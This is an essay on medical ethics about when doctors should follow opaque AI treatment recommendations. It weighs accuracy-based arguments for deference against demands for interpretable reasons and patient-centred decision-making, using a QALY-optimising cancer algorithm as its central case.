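# When doctors should follow opaque AI recommendations, and when it matters what the AI was trained to optimise

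## What an opaque recommendation is, and what it means to defer to one

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate and, in some specialties, suggest treatments. Many of these systems are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that the doctors who use them, and often the engineers who built them, cannot trace how a patient's data led to the output. On some tasks, such systems may still do better than doctors on average. Philosophers and medical ethicists disagree about what a doctor should do when her judgement conflicts with the output of an opaque system that has a good record.

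Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, describe this case. Alice has just learned that she has advanced cancer. Her doctors give her months to live, and she wants to be there for her granddaughter's birth in about six months. Her physician, Bob, enters her details into an algorithm that optimises for quality-adjusted life-years. It recommends palliative care, which here means treating her for comfort and not treating the cancer. Bob cannot tell her why. His own clinical judgement favours chemotherapy, but he recommends palliative care because studies have shown that the algorithm's recommendations lead, on average, to better medical outcomes than physicians' unaided judgement.

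The three authors use the case to argue that doctors owe patients a justification they can assess, but Bob's predicament is interesting even if one doesn't accept that. The case is not far-fetched, since IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

### What the output already contains

Bob's algorithm gave him a recommendation rather than a prediction. A prediction states a fact or its probability, such as a 12% chance of cancer, while a recommendation names or ranks actions. Getting from a probability to an action requires judging which outcomes are worse, so doctors who agree about the probability can still disagree about the action. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature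 baby. Some physicians would start antibiotics at once, because waiting means catching some infections late. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups accept the algorithm's finding and think they are putting safety first. If the system had instead output "give antibiotics", the choice between these approaches would have been made before any doctor saw the case.

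The review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* distinguishes prognostic systems, which estimate outcomes such as death or readmission, from therapeutic systems, which propose treatments or doses, and acknowledges that some products do more than one job. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration said it would not enforce its medical-device rules against decision-support software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided the software meets the other statutory criteria, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*.

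Prediction and recommendation are not perfectly distinct. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that even a diagnostic algorithm may carry assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body. But a treatment recommendation carries far more assumptions of this kind, and in Alice's case we can say where the weighing came from.

It came from the training objective, the quantity that a system's makers trained it to maximise or reproduce. Here that quantity is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality between 0 and 1. Two years at a quality of 0.5 count the same as one year in full health. The measure makes it possible to compare a longer, harder life with a shorter, easier one, but it ignores dates, and Alice cares about a date. The week in which a grandchild is born scores the same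 as any other week of equal health. The objective match is the degree to which an objective weighs outcomes as this particular patient would. Here the match appears poor, though it is hard to say how much that should worry Bob.

It should worry him because medical ethicists widely accept the norm of shared decision-making, under which doctor and patient choose the treatment together in the light of the patient's values. Muralidharan and colleagues describe versions ranging from the physician deciding based only on the patient's situation to the physician supplying information and the patient deciding. They note that every version except the most paternalistic takes the patient's priorities into account. An algorithm that trades comfort against time at a fixed rate adds values that neither Alice nor Bob chose.

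### How the makers can know the objective and not the reasons

Because of how machine learning systems are developed, people can know what a system was trained to do and how often it succeeds without knowing how it works.

In conventional software a programmer writes the rule that turns inputs into outputs, but a machine-learning system derives its rule from examples. Its makers assemble thousands of past cases, each with the patient's details and a label giving the answer they count as correct. For a skin-cancer detector the label might be the diagnosis. For Bob's system it is whichever treatment medical experts stipulate as maximising QALYs, on some definition of a QALY. The program uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the details of a case into an output. During training the computer runs the cases through the program, compares each output with its label and slightly adjusts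 the weights to bring later outputs closer, repeating this until the outputs mostly agree with the labels.

The makers then test the system on different cases, whose labels they also know. If it agrees with the label in 930 cases out of 1,000, its error rate is 7%. The makers know the objective because they chose the labels, and they can measure the error rate without reading the weights. But they don't know how the weights produced "palliative care" from Alice's details. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that, after testing, Bob can know that the recommended treatment will probably maximise QALYs without knowing whether the system calculates QALYs at all. It may have learned some other pattern in the records that usually leads to the same treatment.

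An error rate also has two limits as evidence for Bob. It is an average over cases like the test cases, so it may not hold at a different hospital. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The more important limit is that an error rate only counts departures from the label. If the label is the QALY-maximising treatment, a system that always picked that treatment would have an error rate of zero, but could still recommend something Alice would never choose. How much Bob can conclude from studies showing "better medical outcomes" therefore depends a good deal on how those studies measured outcomes.

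### Three sources of opacity, and two ways of reducing it

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why a system may be opaque. A company or state may keep its workings secret. The workings may be open to inspection, but people without technical training may not understand them. Or the opacity may arise from the nature of machine learning and the scale on which it operates.

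Some models are opaque because they are secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, as a black box because it is proprietary. Its owner could end this secrecy by publishing the model, and a course in statistics would help a judge who could not understand what was published. Neither remedy would remove the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* explains that an expert can troubleshoot the code behind ChatGPT but cannot interpret its many weights or the billions of calculations it makes with them. This is the opacity at issue for Bob. Durán and Jongsma set the other sources of opacity aside, as do Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) in *Critical Engagement*.

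Muralidharan and colleagues go further and claim that it is impossible in principle to determine why a black-box system gave a particular output. The case requires only that Bob cannot determine this while Alice is sitting in front of him.

Some useful models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough that a person can see how they work from their structure. Examples include a short list of if-then rules or a sum in which each factor has a fixed weight. Rudin describes a three-rule model that uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. She argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, particularly when the data are meaningful items, such as a defendant's age, rather than raw images. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on interpretable models would defeat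 the purpose of using AI. This dispute matters because Bob's dilemma assumes that the best available system is opaque. If Rudin is right about cancer treatment, the hospital could have avoided the dilemma by buying or building an interpretable system that was just as accurate.

A post-hoc explanation leaves the opaque system unchanged and uses a second method to explain its output afterwards. LIME, for example, fits a simple equation that imitates the opaque system for patients similar to the one at hand. For Alice, it might show that her age and the spread of her tumour pushed the output towards palliative care. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the system computed. Rudin observes that fidelity cannot be perfect, since a perfect imitation would make the original model redundant. She adds that an imitation can match the model's outputs and still misdescribe how the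 model produced them. For example, a model may predict re-arrest from age and criminal history alone, but because race is correlated with both in the data, an explanation could accurately reproduce the model's predictions while citing the defendant's race as the reason.

Even a faithful explanation describes the model, not the disease. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that neither LIME nor SHAP, a similar technique, establishes a biological mechanism or a cause.

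### Believing, acting and deferring

Being satisfied that the system is reliable helps Bob decide what to believe, but it does less to settle what he should do. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, an algorithm's diagnosis may justify a clinician in believing that a patient has cancer without justifying her in giving chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma, whom they are answering, agree on this point, holding that reliability justifies trust in a system's results but that a physician still needs to deliberate before acting on them. Ganapini (2021), summarising their paper in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, uses the term "doxastic trust" for coming to believe what the system's output states, and "pragmatic trust" for treating that output as a sufficient reason for a decision.

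The gap between belief and treatment is easy to see with a diagnosis, because a belief about a tumour is plainly different from a course of drugs. It is harder to see with a recommendation. If the system outputs "palliative care", Bob could conclude from how its makers trained and tested it that palliative care will probably bring Alice more QALYs than chemotherapy. The system's record supports that factual claim. But to recommend palliative care, Bob also needs the premise that the treatment with the most QALYs is the right one for Alice, and the record has no bearing on that. Véliz and colleagues worry that opacity makes this premise hard to examine, since neither patient nor clinician can tell what judgements about pain or longevity the recommendation reflects.

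Bob nevertheless acts on it, and so he defers. Deference here means acting on the system's output instead of one's own contrary judgement, without being able to check the system's reasons. If Bob had favoured palliative care all along, he would have been agreeing with the system rather than deferring to it when he gave Alice the same advice. If the system had pointed him to a test result he had overlooked, and that result had changed his mind, he would have been judging for himself.

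Bob could also have given the output some weight without deferring to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a "total evidence" view, on which the output of a trustworthy system is a contributory reason that the user weighs together with the reasons she already has. On the rival view, the output is a pre-emptive reason, which replaces her own evidence. (The paper uses "deference" for both, which is wider than the usage here.) If Bob added the output to his evidence, he would weigh it alongside his examination of Alice and his experience with similar patients, and he might decide either way. Where the system's record is much better than his, the output will often outweigh everything else, and the two approaches will lead to the same treatment. They can lead to different treatments when Bob has strong evidence of his own.

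Adding other information to an output is hard if nobody can see what the output already includes. Rudin describes this difficulty in the courts, where the COMPAS score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges must somehow factor that in themselves, and many may not know that the score omits it. Bob is in a worse position, because if he thinks Alice is unusually robust for her age, he cannot tell whether the system has already counted that in her favour or missed it.

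Deference can be a considered policy, unlike automation bias, which is the tendency to accept automated advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. It produces errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, where she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies this distinction to clinical work. Experience protects only partly against the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly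 fell from 82% to 46%. Bob defers because of the studies, so on the facts given it would be unfair to attribute his choice to automation bias. But a colleague who followed the AI without thinking would have given Alice the same advice, and she could not have told the difference.

Writers have given five main answers about what Bob should have done. Some think he was right to follow the system, because patients do better on average when their doctor follows a system with a better record than the doctor's own. Others want him to have reasons he can examine, which Lim and colleagues value because they let a doctor catch a mistake in how the system reached its recommendation or learn something she had missed. A third group thinks the system had the wrong objective for this patient and should have weighed comfort against time as Alice does, perhaps by taking her preferences as an input. Muralidharan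 and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, and hold that Alice must be able to see for herself why the treatment fits her values. Kempt and Nagel, whose proposal Lim and colleagues discuss, would treat the output as something like a second opinion, so that when it contradicts Bob's judgement, another doctor has to resolve the disagreement.

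## The case for following the more accurate system

The simplest defence of Bob is that his patients benefit from the algorithm's better record only if he sometimes follows it when he thinks it is wrong. If he consulted it about every patient but overrode it whenever he disagreed, they would get exactly the treatments he would have chosen without it. Defenders of this view may regret that he can't see the algorithm's reasons, but they don't think this entitles him to give Alice the treatment that is less likely to help her.

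### Formulas against clinical judgement

The view is older than machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert considers the available information and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines the information by fixed rules. About twenty studies had compared the two by then, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician, even though the clinicians in several studies had information that the formula lacked. (Meehl at first scored one study as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics were faulty and it should have counted as a draw.)

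Many more comparisons followed. Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies from a wide range of fields, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, finds that his early conclusion has stood up extremely well.

Meehl also defended applying group statistics to individuals. If one treatment helps 70 in 100 patients like Alice and another helps 50, she has good reason to prefer the first, even though she will be treated only once and cannot know from these rates what will happen to her.

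This research supports Bob only indirectly. Meehl's formulas beat expert judgement without being opaque, since most were simple equations that a clinician could have worked through by hand. Rudin could therefore cite them as readily as Bob could. The formulas also made predictions, whereas Bob's algorithm recommends a treatment. Meehl did establish that an expert's confidence in her own reading of a case is poor evidence that she will outperform a formula.

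### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London extended the argument to opaque systems in 2019. Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, draw on his claim that opacity is already routine in medicine. London contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will bear its load because they have a nearly complete theory of loads and materials. Doctors have no such theory of the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Prince and Savulescu add the example of paracetamol, which pharmacies sell over the counter. In each case, evidence that the drug is safe and works justifies using it.

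London also argues that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group. London concludes that tested accuracy should come before explanation in medicine, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models will lead to more deaths.

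He thinks doctors need more than a good score to trust a system. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the task on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to compare systems with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and hospitals to keep auditing the systems afterwards.

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the restriction matters. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true, but only because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low score would have endangered the patient. Many people take this case as an argument for interpretable models. London replies that the network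 correctly predicted the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use its prediction to decide who needs care.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this general position the "Validation View". On this view, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and devices. Holm accepts that such testing may be enough for some decisions but doubts that it is enough where doctor and patient are supposed to deliberate together. The literature is split. Prince and Savulescu cite a systematic review in which 27 papers argued against requiring explanations of medical AI and 17 argued for it.

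### Computational reliabilism

London's examples show that doctors rely on things they can't explain. Durán and Jongsma offer a theory of why this can be reasonable. They call it computational reliabilism, after reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On that view, a person with good eyesight can know there is a cup on the table without knowing any optics.

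Their example is a system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor who can't follow the calculation may still be justified in believing that a dose is right, because it came from a process that gives the right dose most of the time. More formally, the theory compares two probabilities. Let T mean that the system's next set of results is trustworthy, R that the system is reliable, and L that its earlier good results came from an unreliable process by luck. Then

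P(T | R) > P(T | L).

If dose-AI had guessed fifty doses and got them all right by chance, its record would look excellent, but the doctor would have no reason to trust the next dose. She therefore needs evidence that the record isn't due to luck.

Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence, or "reliability indicators", from earlier work on computer simulations by Durán and Formanek. A hospital can gather all four without interpreting the system's internal parameters. The first is verification and validation, in which developers check the system's results against known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of a simplification in it. Dose-AI would fail such a test if a trivial change in how the hospital records a patient's weight doubled the dose. The other two are the history of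 successes and failures in building and using such systems, and expert judgement, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine.

Durán and Jongsma argue that using a second program to explain an opaque algorithm only moves the problem of trust to the second program. Suppose algorithm A classifies skin lesions, and program P produces readable rules linking a mole's size, shape and colour to A's verdict of "melanoma". The doctor reads the rules and believes she now understands A. But she can't survey P's workings either, and P may have left out variables that mattered to A. Using a third program to check P would raise the same problem. Eventually she has to accept some program because it has a good record, and she could have accepted A for the same reason to begin with.

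This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone, but it has much less force against interpretable models. People can read Rudin's three-rule model of re-arrest without a second program to explain it, so the regress doesn't start. To answer Rudin, Durán and Jongsma have to rely on their other claim, that giving up opaque systems would mean giving up much of what makes AI useful, and whether that is true depends on the task.

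Durán and Jongsma argue that a justified belief alone doesn't settle what the doctor should do. The same finding can support different actions, as it did for the premature babies at risk of sepsis. Doctors and patients may also rank values differently, and medicine has open disputes about which risks are acceptable and even whether some illnesses exist. They consider a system that ranks treatments by how much they lengthen life, and a patient who would rather suffer less. They think the lack of choice, rather than the system's opacity, threatens her autonomy. If the system listed several suitable treatments and the doctor explained their risks and side effects, she could choose according to her own values even if nobody understood the algorithm.

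So two leading defenders of opaque systems would not defend everything Bob did. They would let him believe that palliative care probably brings Alice more QALYs, but would expect him to talk to her about what she wanted from the time she had left. He might then rightly recommend chemotherapy.

### When doctor and system disagree

In 2020 Grote and Berens considered a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree about a diagnosis with equal confidence. The dermatologist could ask a colleague what he had seen, and one of them might discover a mistake, but she cannot question the algorithm in this way. Grote and Berens conclude that machine learning may make diagnosis more accurate overall while making it harder for the clinician to judge how reliable a particular diagnosis is.

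*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to resolve a disagreement between doctor and system, which is to add their probabilities together and rescale them. If the dermatologist puts the chance of melanoma at 90% and the algorithm puts it at 10%, the combined figure is 50%, which is high enough to justify a biopsy that would settle the matter. Bob has no equivalent of a biopsy. Equal weighting also makes sense only if the doctor and the system are equally reliable. Someone who thinks the system has the better record will give its figure more weight, and if its output is a pre-emptive reason, the dermatologist's 90% doesn't count at all.

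Simple arithmetic supports following the more accurate system. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and that over many cases the system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they never make the same mistake, the system alone is right in 20% of all cases and the doctor alone in 10%, so the system is right in two out of three disagreements. If the doctor also errs in every case where the system errs, the system is right in all of them. However much their errors overlap, the system is right in at least two-thirds of disagreements. A doctor who knows only the two records and that they disagree should therefore expect the system to be right, however sure she feels. To justify overriding it, she needs to know something about this case that makes the overall records a poor guide.

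Defenders add that human experts are opaque too. A dermatologist who says that a mole "looks wrong" may not know what produced her impression, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be rationalisations. Durán and Jongsma cite work by Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that critics hold AI to a standard of transparency they would never impose on people. London also argues that an algorithm's reliability is easier to measure and improve than a clinician's. A hospital can test an algorithm on ten thousand old cases, which would be impractical with a dermatologist.

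Prince and Savulescu discuss an objection from Kempt and colleagues, who argue that a doctor who can't explain how an MRI scanner works can find an engineer who can, but with a black box there may be nobody to ask. Prince and Savulescu answer that nobody can fully explain how some drugs work either. This shows that explanation can't be an absolute requirement for good medicine. But a colleague who can't fully explain her diagnosis can still say whether she noticed the patient's kidney disease, and the fact that human reasoning is also opaque is no reason to think such answers are worthless.

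### What "more accurate" means

The argument assumes that the system is more accurate, and this varies from task to task. Prince and Savulescu cite a Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, that diagnosed four times as accurately as experienced physicians, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or chatbots. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* is a meta-analysis of systems that look for a blocked major artery in the brain on a CT scan. Systems that combined the scan with clinical information found 81% of blockages (range of uncertainty 64–92%), while expert readers found 62% (48–75%), so the ranges overlap. *Identifying the diagnostic utility of artificial intelligence for elbow effusion detection* found no significant difference between AI and physicians in detecting fluid in the elbow joint.

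Sometimes it isn't clear whether the AI or the doctor is more accurate. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, an evidence review, reports a comparison in which AI correctly flagged 98% of people with a condition (its sensitivity), while radiologists flagged only 48%. On the same images, the AI correctly cleared 38% of people without the condition (its specificity), while the radiologists cleared 96%.

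In a set of 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them abnormal, the AI would at those rates miss 4 abnormal images and raise 496 false alarms, while the radiologists would miss 104 and raise 32. The AI would make 500 errors in total and the radiologists 136. A doctor looking for early cancers might well still prefer the AI, because preferring it means treating a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. People can agree on every figure and still disagree about that, so following "the more accurate system" requires a judgement about which outcomes matter more.

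### Better on average, worse for some patients

A system can also have the better overall record and still be the wrong one to follow for a group of patients the doctor can identify. In this invented example, a doctor and a system each choose between two treatments for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have kidney disease.

| Patients | Doctor chooses correctly | System chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|
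| 900 without kidney disease | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| 100 with kidney disease | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 860 (86%) |

If the doctor always follows the system, 60 more patients get the right treatment than if she never does, but the patients with kidney disease do much worse. The best policy is to follow the system for the 900 patients without kidney disease and her own judgement for the 100 with it, which gets 890 cases right. Someone who argues for following the more accurate system can accept this policy, because it relies on whichever of the two is more accurate for each patient.

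The doctor can adopt the better policy only if the developers tested the system separately on patients with kidney disease and published the result. She may also want to know how accurate it is for those over 80, and for those over 80 who also have diabetes, but tests soon have too few patients in such narrow groups to give a reliable answer. If a test included only ten patients from a group and the system was right about five, its true success rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to about 80%.

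Alice may belong to a group like this, made up of patients who care more about living to a particular date than about their total QALYs. A test scored in QALYs would never show this.

Prince and Savulescu treat unequal accuracy partly as a failure of accuracy. They point out that a system that doesn't work for women is less accurate than existing care for half the population. They note that some writers, including Savulescu in earlier work, accept tools that work only for certain groups, but Prince and Savulescu reject a black box that is accurate only for a privileged group. They also think that bias is easier to test for in an algorithm than in a doctor, and that regulators should require such tests before approval.

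Reliability can also change over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that estimates how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory has raised the rate of severe cancer in one postcode, so when a scan is ambiguous, the algorithm correctly gives a higher estimate for people who live there. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still gives higher estimates for that postcode, and some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

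Such overtreatment is hard to spot because the patients recover and their doctors have good reason to record a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would expose the problem, not the indicators that Durán and Jongsma propose. They also question the comparison with aspirin, because the way aspirin works stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data, and the people who build an algorithm decide how it works.

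In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply that they never meant the indicators as a fixed list. They say others can add to it or rank its items, and different combinations justify different degrees of trust. They accept one commentator's suggestion of measuring the uncertainty in a system's outputs, and add that physicians should understand the input data and its quality and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. They don't address the factory or the unnecessary operations. However, an open list leaves room for randomised trials and regular retesting, both of which fit London's proposals. With those added, I see no objection in principle left in the factory case.

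The drawback is that Bob's trust then depends on work that other people have to keep doing, and he can't tell from the output whether they have done it.

### Necessary but rarely sufficient

Prince and Savulescu accept much of the case for accuracy but do not treat it as decisive. They argue that using an opaque system can be justified only if it is at least as accurate or reliable as doctors, and that there must usually be some further reason to use it. They reject blanket bans, such as the one they attribute to Australia's medicines regulator, and reason from particular cases instead.

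In one of these, a woman has had chronic pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque system proposes a treatment plan that substantially reduced pain in 70% of patients in clinical trials. Her doctor disagrees and offers a treatment with a 50% chance of success and an explanation of why it should work. Based on success rates alone, she should choose the first. But Prince and Savulescu point out that women with such conditions often wait years for a diagnosis and meet doctors who disbelieve them, so an explanation might itself bring relief. They think the doctor should offer her both treatments and let her decide.

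Urgency strengthens the case for following the system. In a life-threatening emergency, doctors often treat patients without explaining the options or obtaining consent, so a missing explanation changes little. But serious conditions are not always urgent. Someone with Huntington's disease may live 15 to 20 years after it begins, which leaves plenty of time to discuss an opaque recommendation. Prince and Savulescu also give weight to access, since a patient in a remote area may have no doctor to consult instead.

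They are most cautious about decisions that depend on values. If an opaque system ranks patients for a liver transplant, a patient who loses out can reasonably ask whether the ranking was fair, and a good record of predicting survival doesn't show that it was. In ordinary treatment, by contrast, they think a patient would be unusual to ask whether a medicine was recommended for normative rather than clinical reasons. Alice's case suggests that this contrast is too sharp. Nobody is competing with her for palliative care, yet the recommendation depends on how the algorithm's makers chose to value her remaining months.

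### How much accuracy people want

Few doctors or patients seem willing to accept a system that only matches current care. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. They described how well humans perform on three tasks and asked how many mistakes an AI should be allowed to make. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need emergency referral, and refers 84 of every 100 true emergencies. Physicians wanted the AI to catch 95, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need it, and both groups wanted the AI to cut that to 50.

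Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the figures may not represent either group well. A much smaller poll had a similar result. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that 44 staff at a Danish radiology department would accept an average error rate of 11.3% from humans reading knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, but only 6.8% from AI.

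London's argument suggests that these demands could harm patients. If a hospital refused a system that caught 94 of 100 emergencies because the public wanted 100, and kept a nurse who caught 84, ten more people would go home with a dangerous condition. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that even a modestly accurate system may be worth having if it saves work or extends access to care. Still, people may have sensible reasons for asking more of a machine. Some writers cited by Prince and Savulescu think an opaque system should meet a higher standard because it can't explain itself. Accuracy also may not be what people care about most. When Ploug and colleagues (2021) studied what the Danish public wanted from AI in hospitals, the most important factor was that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, followed by explainability and then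 by testing for discrimination.

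## The case for requiring reasons a doctor can examine

Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, agree that a doctor should normally follow a system that is better than she is, but they argue that two of her duties conflict when that system is opaque. On their account, her duty to the evidence requires her to bring her verdict into line with that of a system that knows more and makes fewer mistakes. But she can then no longer share information and deliberation with her patient, because she doesn't have the system's reasons herself. They leave open which duty should take priority.

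### Two duties in conflict

The argument that doctors have a duty to follow an AI system compares the system to a specialist. A general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI image should adopt a specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more and reads such images more reliably. If a system is more knowledgeable and reliable than the specialist, she should likewise adopt its reading.

Bjerring and Busch assume that future systems will be superior. The evidence they cite for existing ones is more modest. One system that decided which patients with retinal disease to refer was wrong in 5.5% of cases, while the two best specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8%. The gap between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see the patient's history and notes. Bjerring and Busch also allow that a doctor's duty to follow AI might be overridden by a patient's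 right to refuse its involvement, or by the doctor's practical know-how that nobody can put into a program.

The duty to the patient comes from patient-centred medicine, which Bjerring and Busch reduce to two ideals. Doctors should treat patients as people with their own values and circumstances, and as equal partners in decisions. Bjerring and Busch see no obvious conflict between opaque AI and the first ideal. If a system designed only to eradicate a disease recommended something that clashed with a patient's values, she and her doctor could look for another treatment. This may be too optimistic. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, warns that digital medicine could lose sight of the individual patient by reducing her to data, and notes that the algorithms processing such data are often opaque. Opacity makes it harder for Bob to fit his advice to Alice. He can ask her what she wants,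 but he can't tell how the recommendation would change if the algorithm gave her granddaughter's birth as much weight as she does.

Bjerring and Busch do see a conflict with equal partnership. In their example, a network trained on millions of patients' records puts Mary's risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. The network is much more accurate than any doctor, but it combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can explain. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only reply that the system is usually right. In a second version, the network also ranks treatments. It gives removing both breasts a high chance of success, and chemotherapy and hormone treatment a low one. Mary strongly prefers the hormone treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of all three treatments, but can't explain why the one she wants scores so badly.

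The missing reason could change what Mary ought to do. Suppose hormone treatment does badly in the records mainly because many patients stop taking the tablets. If Mary is sure she would keep taking them, the low figure is a poor guide to her own chances. But if the treatment does badly because tumours like hers don't respond to it, continuing to take the tablets won't help. An interpretable model might not settle which explanation is right, since it would show which facts lowered the score and not why the treatment failed, but her doctor could use those facts to start looking for the cause.

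Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They complain that many authors who demand explanations assume that using an opaque system means letting it decide. Bjerring and Busch try not to do this by describing the systems as decision aids that doctors are free to disregard. But a doctor who always aligns her verdict with an aid has in practice let it decide. The conflict Bjerring and Busch describe therefore depends as much on the duty to align as on opacity, and a critic can avoid it by denying that duty.

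### Whether lithium is a fair comparison

Doctors already prescribe lithium without knowing how it works, and defenders of opaque systems will object that patients still seem able to take part in the decision. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can tell her patient who was in the lithium trials and how the researchers measured the effect. She may have nothing comparable to say about an opaque network. Its recommendation might depend on some mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would mean nothing to the patient even if an engineer could extract it.

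Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, adds that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led her to prescribe it. If the lithium trials had included hardly anyone of the patient's age or ethnicity, she could have decided differently. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can make the same check on an opaque system by comparing her patient with the people whose data trained it. Chan anticipates this reply and points out that even if the data include many people like her patient, the doctor may still be unable to tell whether the model gave their shared features any weight.

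Each side is right about a different question. A doctor needs to know how a system performed on similar people to judge whether its record applies to her patient, and developers can measure that without inspecting the system's weights. But she also needs to know what the system took into account so that she can tell the patient why this treatment is more suitable than another.

### Explanation as part of care

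Chan's main argument is that explaining is part of treating someone well. A patient may refuse to believe an upsetting diagnosis, and a doctor who can explain how she reached it is more likely to persuade him to accept treatment in time. Explaining also respects his dignity, because he gets an informative answer instead of a dismissal. When he has to choose a treatment, he needs advice from someone who understands why each option is on the list. Later he may need a reason to continue despite the side effects, and his doctor may need to know roughly how the treatment works to relieve those effects without undermining it.

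These claims are about what helps patients, so evidence could count for or against them. Chan cites a study in which patients were more likely to keep to their treatment if their doctor had answered all their questions. This is fairly weak support for requiring a system's reasons, because Bob can answer many of Alice's likely questions about palliative care without knowing why the algorithm recommended it. For example, she may ask whether she will be in pain and whether she can stay at home.

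Chan would permit doctors to use opaque systems in two situations. In the first, the system works like a spellchecker, suggesting something the doctor had missed and can then confirm for herself. In the second, the patient's situation is so desperate that he loses little by going without an explanation, and he gives informed consent. If the doctor still disagrees with the system's recommendation after consulting a colleague, Chan thinks the doctor may keep to her own judgement. The doctor may also tell the patient about the disagreement and let him decide.

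Chan therefore denies the duty to align, which implies that Bob should not have dropped his recommendation of chemotherapy merely because the algorithm disagreed. The exception for desperate cases probably doesn't cover him. Chan means it for patients whose doctors have no good explanation or effective treatment left, and although Alice's prognosis is poor, Bob still has a treatment he believes in.

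Chan's rule sacrifices accuracy when a system has a better record than the doctor, because the system will be right more often than she is when they disagree. Her patients would still benefit when the system's recommendation prompted her to see that it was right, but not when it was right and she couldn't see that it was. Chan acknowledges that these systems are attractive because they can find answers that doctors can't. Effective treatment is one of the values behind the rule, so a large enough gap in accuracy counts against the rule even by the values used to support it.

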